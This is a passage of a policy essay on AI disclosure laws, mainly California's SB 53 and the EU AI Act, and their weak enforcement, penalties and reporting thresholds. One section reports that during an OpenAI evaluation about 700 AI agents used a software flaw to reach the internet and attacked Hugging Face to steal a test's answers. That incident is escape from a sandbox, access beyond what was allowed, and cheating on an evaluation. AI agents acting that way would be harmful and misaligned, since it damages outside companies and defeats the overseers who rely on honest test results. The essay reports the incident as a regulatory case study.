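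SB 53 also lets the state penalise a company for departing from its own framework. The first public allegation came within weeks, when the Midas Project, a campaign group, said OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyber risk, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it accepted that the wording was "ambiguous". Such a departure would previously have been only a broken promise, but under SB 53 it could be a legal violation. The ambiguity helps OpenAI, so the law gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks.

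Outsiders can compare a company's framework with its system card, as the Midas Project did, but they cannot see whether staff followed the framework. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly concludes that the law produces statements of intention rather than verified compliance.

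Late amendments weakened the law further. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. They also exempted companies from publishing their assessments of the risks from models they use internally, which the state now receives in confidence. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that companies could protect their secrets and still publish high-level summaries or redacted reports on such models, which would at least show readers that an assessment existed.

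### A cyberattack below the reporting threshold

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. In the summer of 2026, during an internal evaluation at OpenAI, AI agents used a software flaw to reach the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. In August an official from the office told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold".

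The public learned about the attack from OpenAI and from investigators whom the company had let in. The investigators could examine only an 18-day period and agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. State Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the attack.

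The episode suggests that SB 53's reporting threshold is in the wrong place. The law is meant to warn the state about dangerous AI, but it did not require a report when hundreds of agents attacked another company. This does not show that the law is useless, since legislators can change the threshold and the duty to publish frameworks is separate.

In November, a year after the law passed, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (2026), a review led by Scott Singer. It describes the law as a way to gather evidence, in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and the government checks their claims. The review praises this approach as a first step but says that California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Several contributors have since taken jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI or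 the Office of Emergency Services. They know the subject well, but these ties are a reason not to treat the review as an audit by outsiders.

From January 2027 the state must publish anonymised yearly summaries of the incidents reported to it, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The summaries may therefore show how often models cause incidents without identifying whose models were involved.

### The EU's duties on general-purpose models

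In the EU, red teaming the most powerful models is a legal duty. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. All providers must publish a summary of their training data, and most must also keep technical documentation. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must run and document adversarial tests and report serious incidents to the AI Office. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply, but the duties apply whether or not a company signs it.

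Most documents about testing go to the AI Office and not to the public, much as exit reports from EU sandboxes usually stay with the authority. But the AI Office can now check them. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, explains that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order changes and have a model taken off the market. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, fines here are subject to the Act's usual ceiling, which is 3% of turnover for a large company. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the ceiling would be €300 million, far more than California's $1 million.

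The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained these powers (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Members of the public, whistleblowers and firms that build products on a model can also complain to it. These are advantages over a voluntary promise, but the answers to the requests are not public. The EU also seems to have learned about the Hugging Face attack late. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had heard about it from a company's blog post.

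Neither California nor the EU appears to have announced a penalty under these rules by early December 2026.

| | White House commitments, 2023 | SB 53 | EU duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public can read | Model reports and whatever else companies choose to publish | Safety frameworks and model reports, with redactions | Training-data summaries and whatever else companies choose to publish |
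| Who can look behind the documents | Nobody, unless the company agrees | The attorney general, by investigating | The AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | None | $1 million per violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Whether law adds disclosure

The timing of new frameworks is the best evidence that the law has had an effect. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. The experts found that these frameworks still sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release.

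But companies had begun publishing such documents before the laws applied. The 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied followed a voluntary agreement at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes publishing system cards with pre-release test results as common practice. The laws may have made these documents longer and harder for companies to abandon.

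Signatories of the EU's Code score slightly higher on the transparency index than other companies, but that may be because open companies are more willing to sign. Most of the difference is in what happens after release, such as usage policies, rather than in testing. Mistral, Europe's leading AI company, came last in the Future of Life Institute's index, and the index's experts urged it to publish a full safety framework. Mistral may have given the AI Office documents that the public cannot see, in which case its low grade would be weak evidence about whether it obeys the law.

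The Hugging Face attack embarrassed OpenAI in the same summer that the EU's enforcement powers began. Fortune (2026) reported that the following month the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. If OpenAI discloses more about outside testing in its next system card, the cause could be the law, the attack, investors' questions or a wish to burden smaller competitors with paperwork.

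Legal duties can move information out of public view. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, which examined 13 organisations, warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour confidential disclosure. California's confidential assessments and the EU's technical documentation are both examples. Giving a regulator the full test report may protect the public better than publishing a vague summary, but only if the regulator has the staff to understand the report and is willing to act on it.

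Disclosure laws have given officials a right to demand some information and to punish companies for false or missing statements, which the White House commitments never did. They have probably also made large developers' published frameworks fuller. But nobody has yet shown that the laws make companies tell the public more about who tested their models and what the testers found.

A better study would use the difference-in-differences method from the research on the FCA's sandbox to compare different items within the same companies' reports. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess catastrophic risks, but not how much their training data overlapped with the test questions. If disclosure of the first item rose much more than disclosure of the second after the law took effect, the law would be a plausible cause of the difference. The researchers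 would have to keep the same items and scoring rules throughout.
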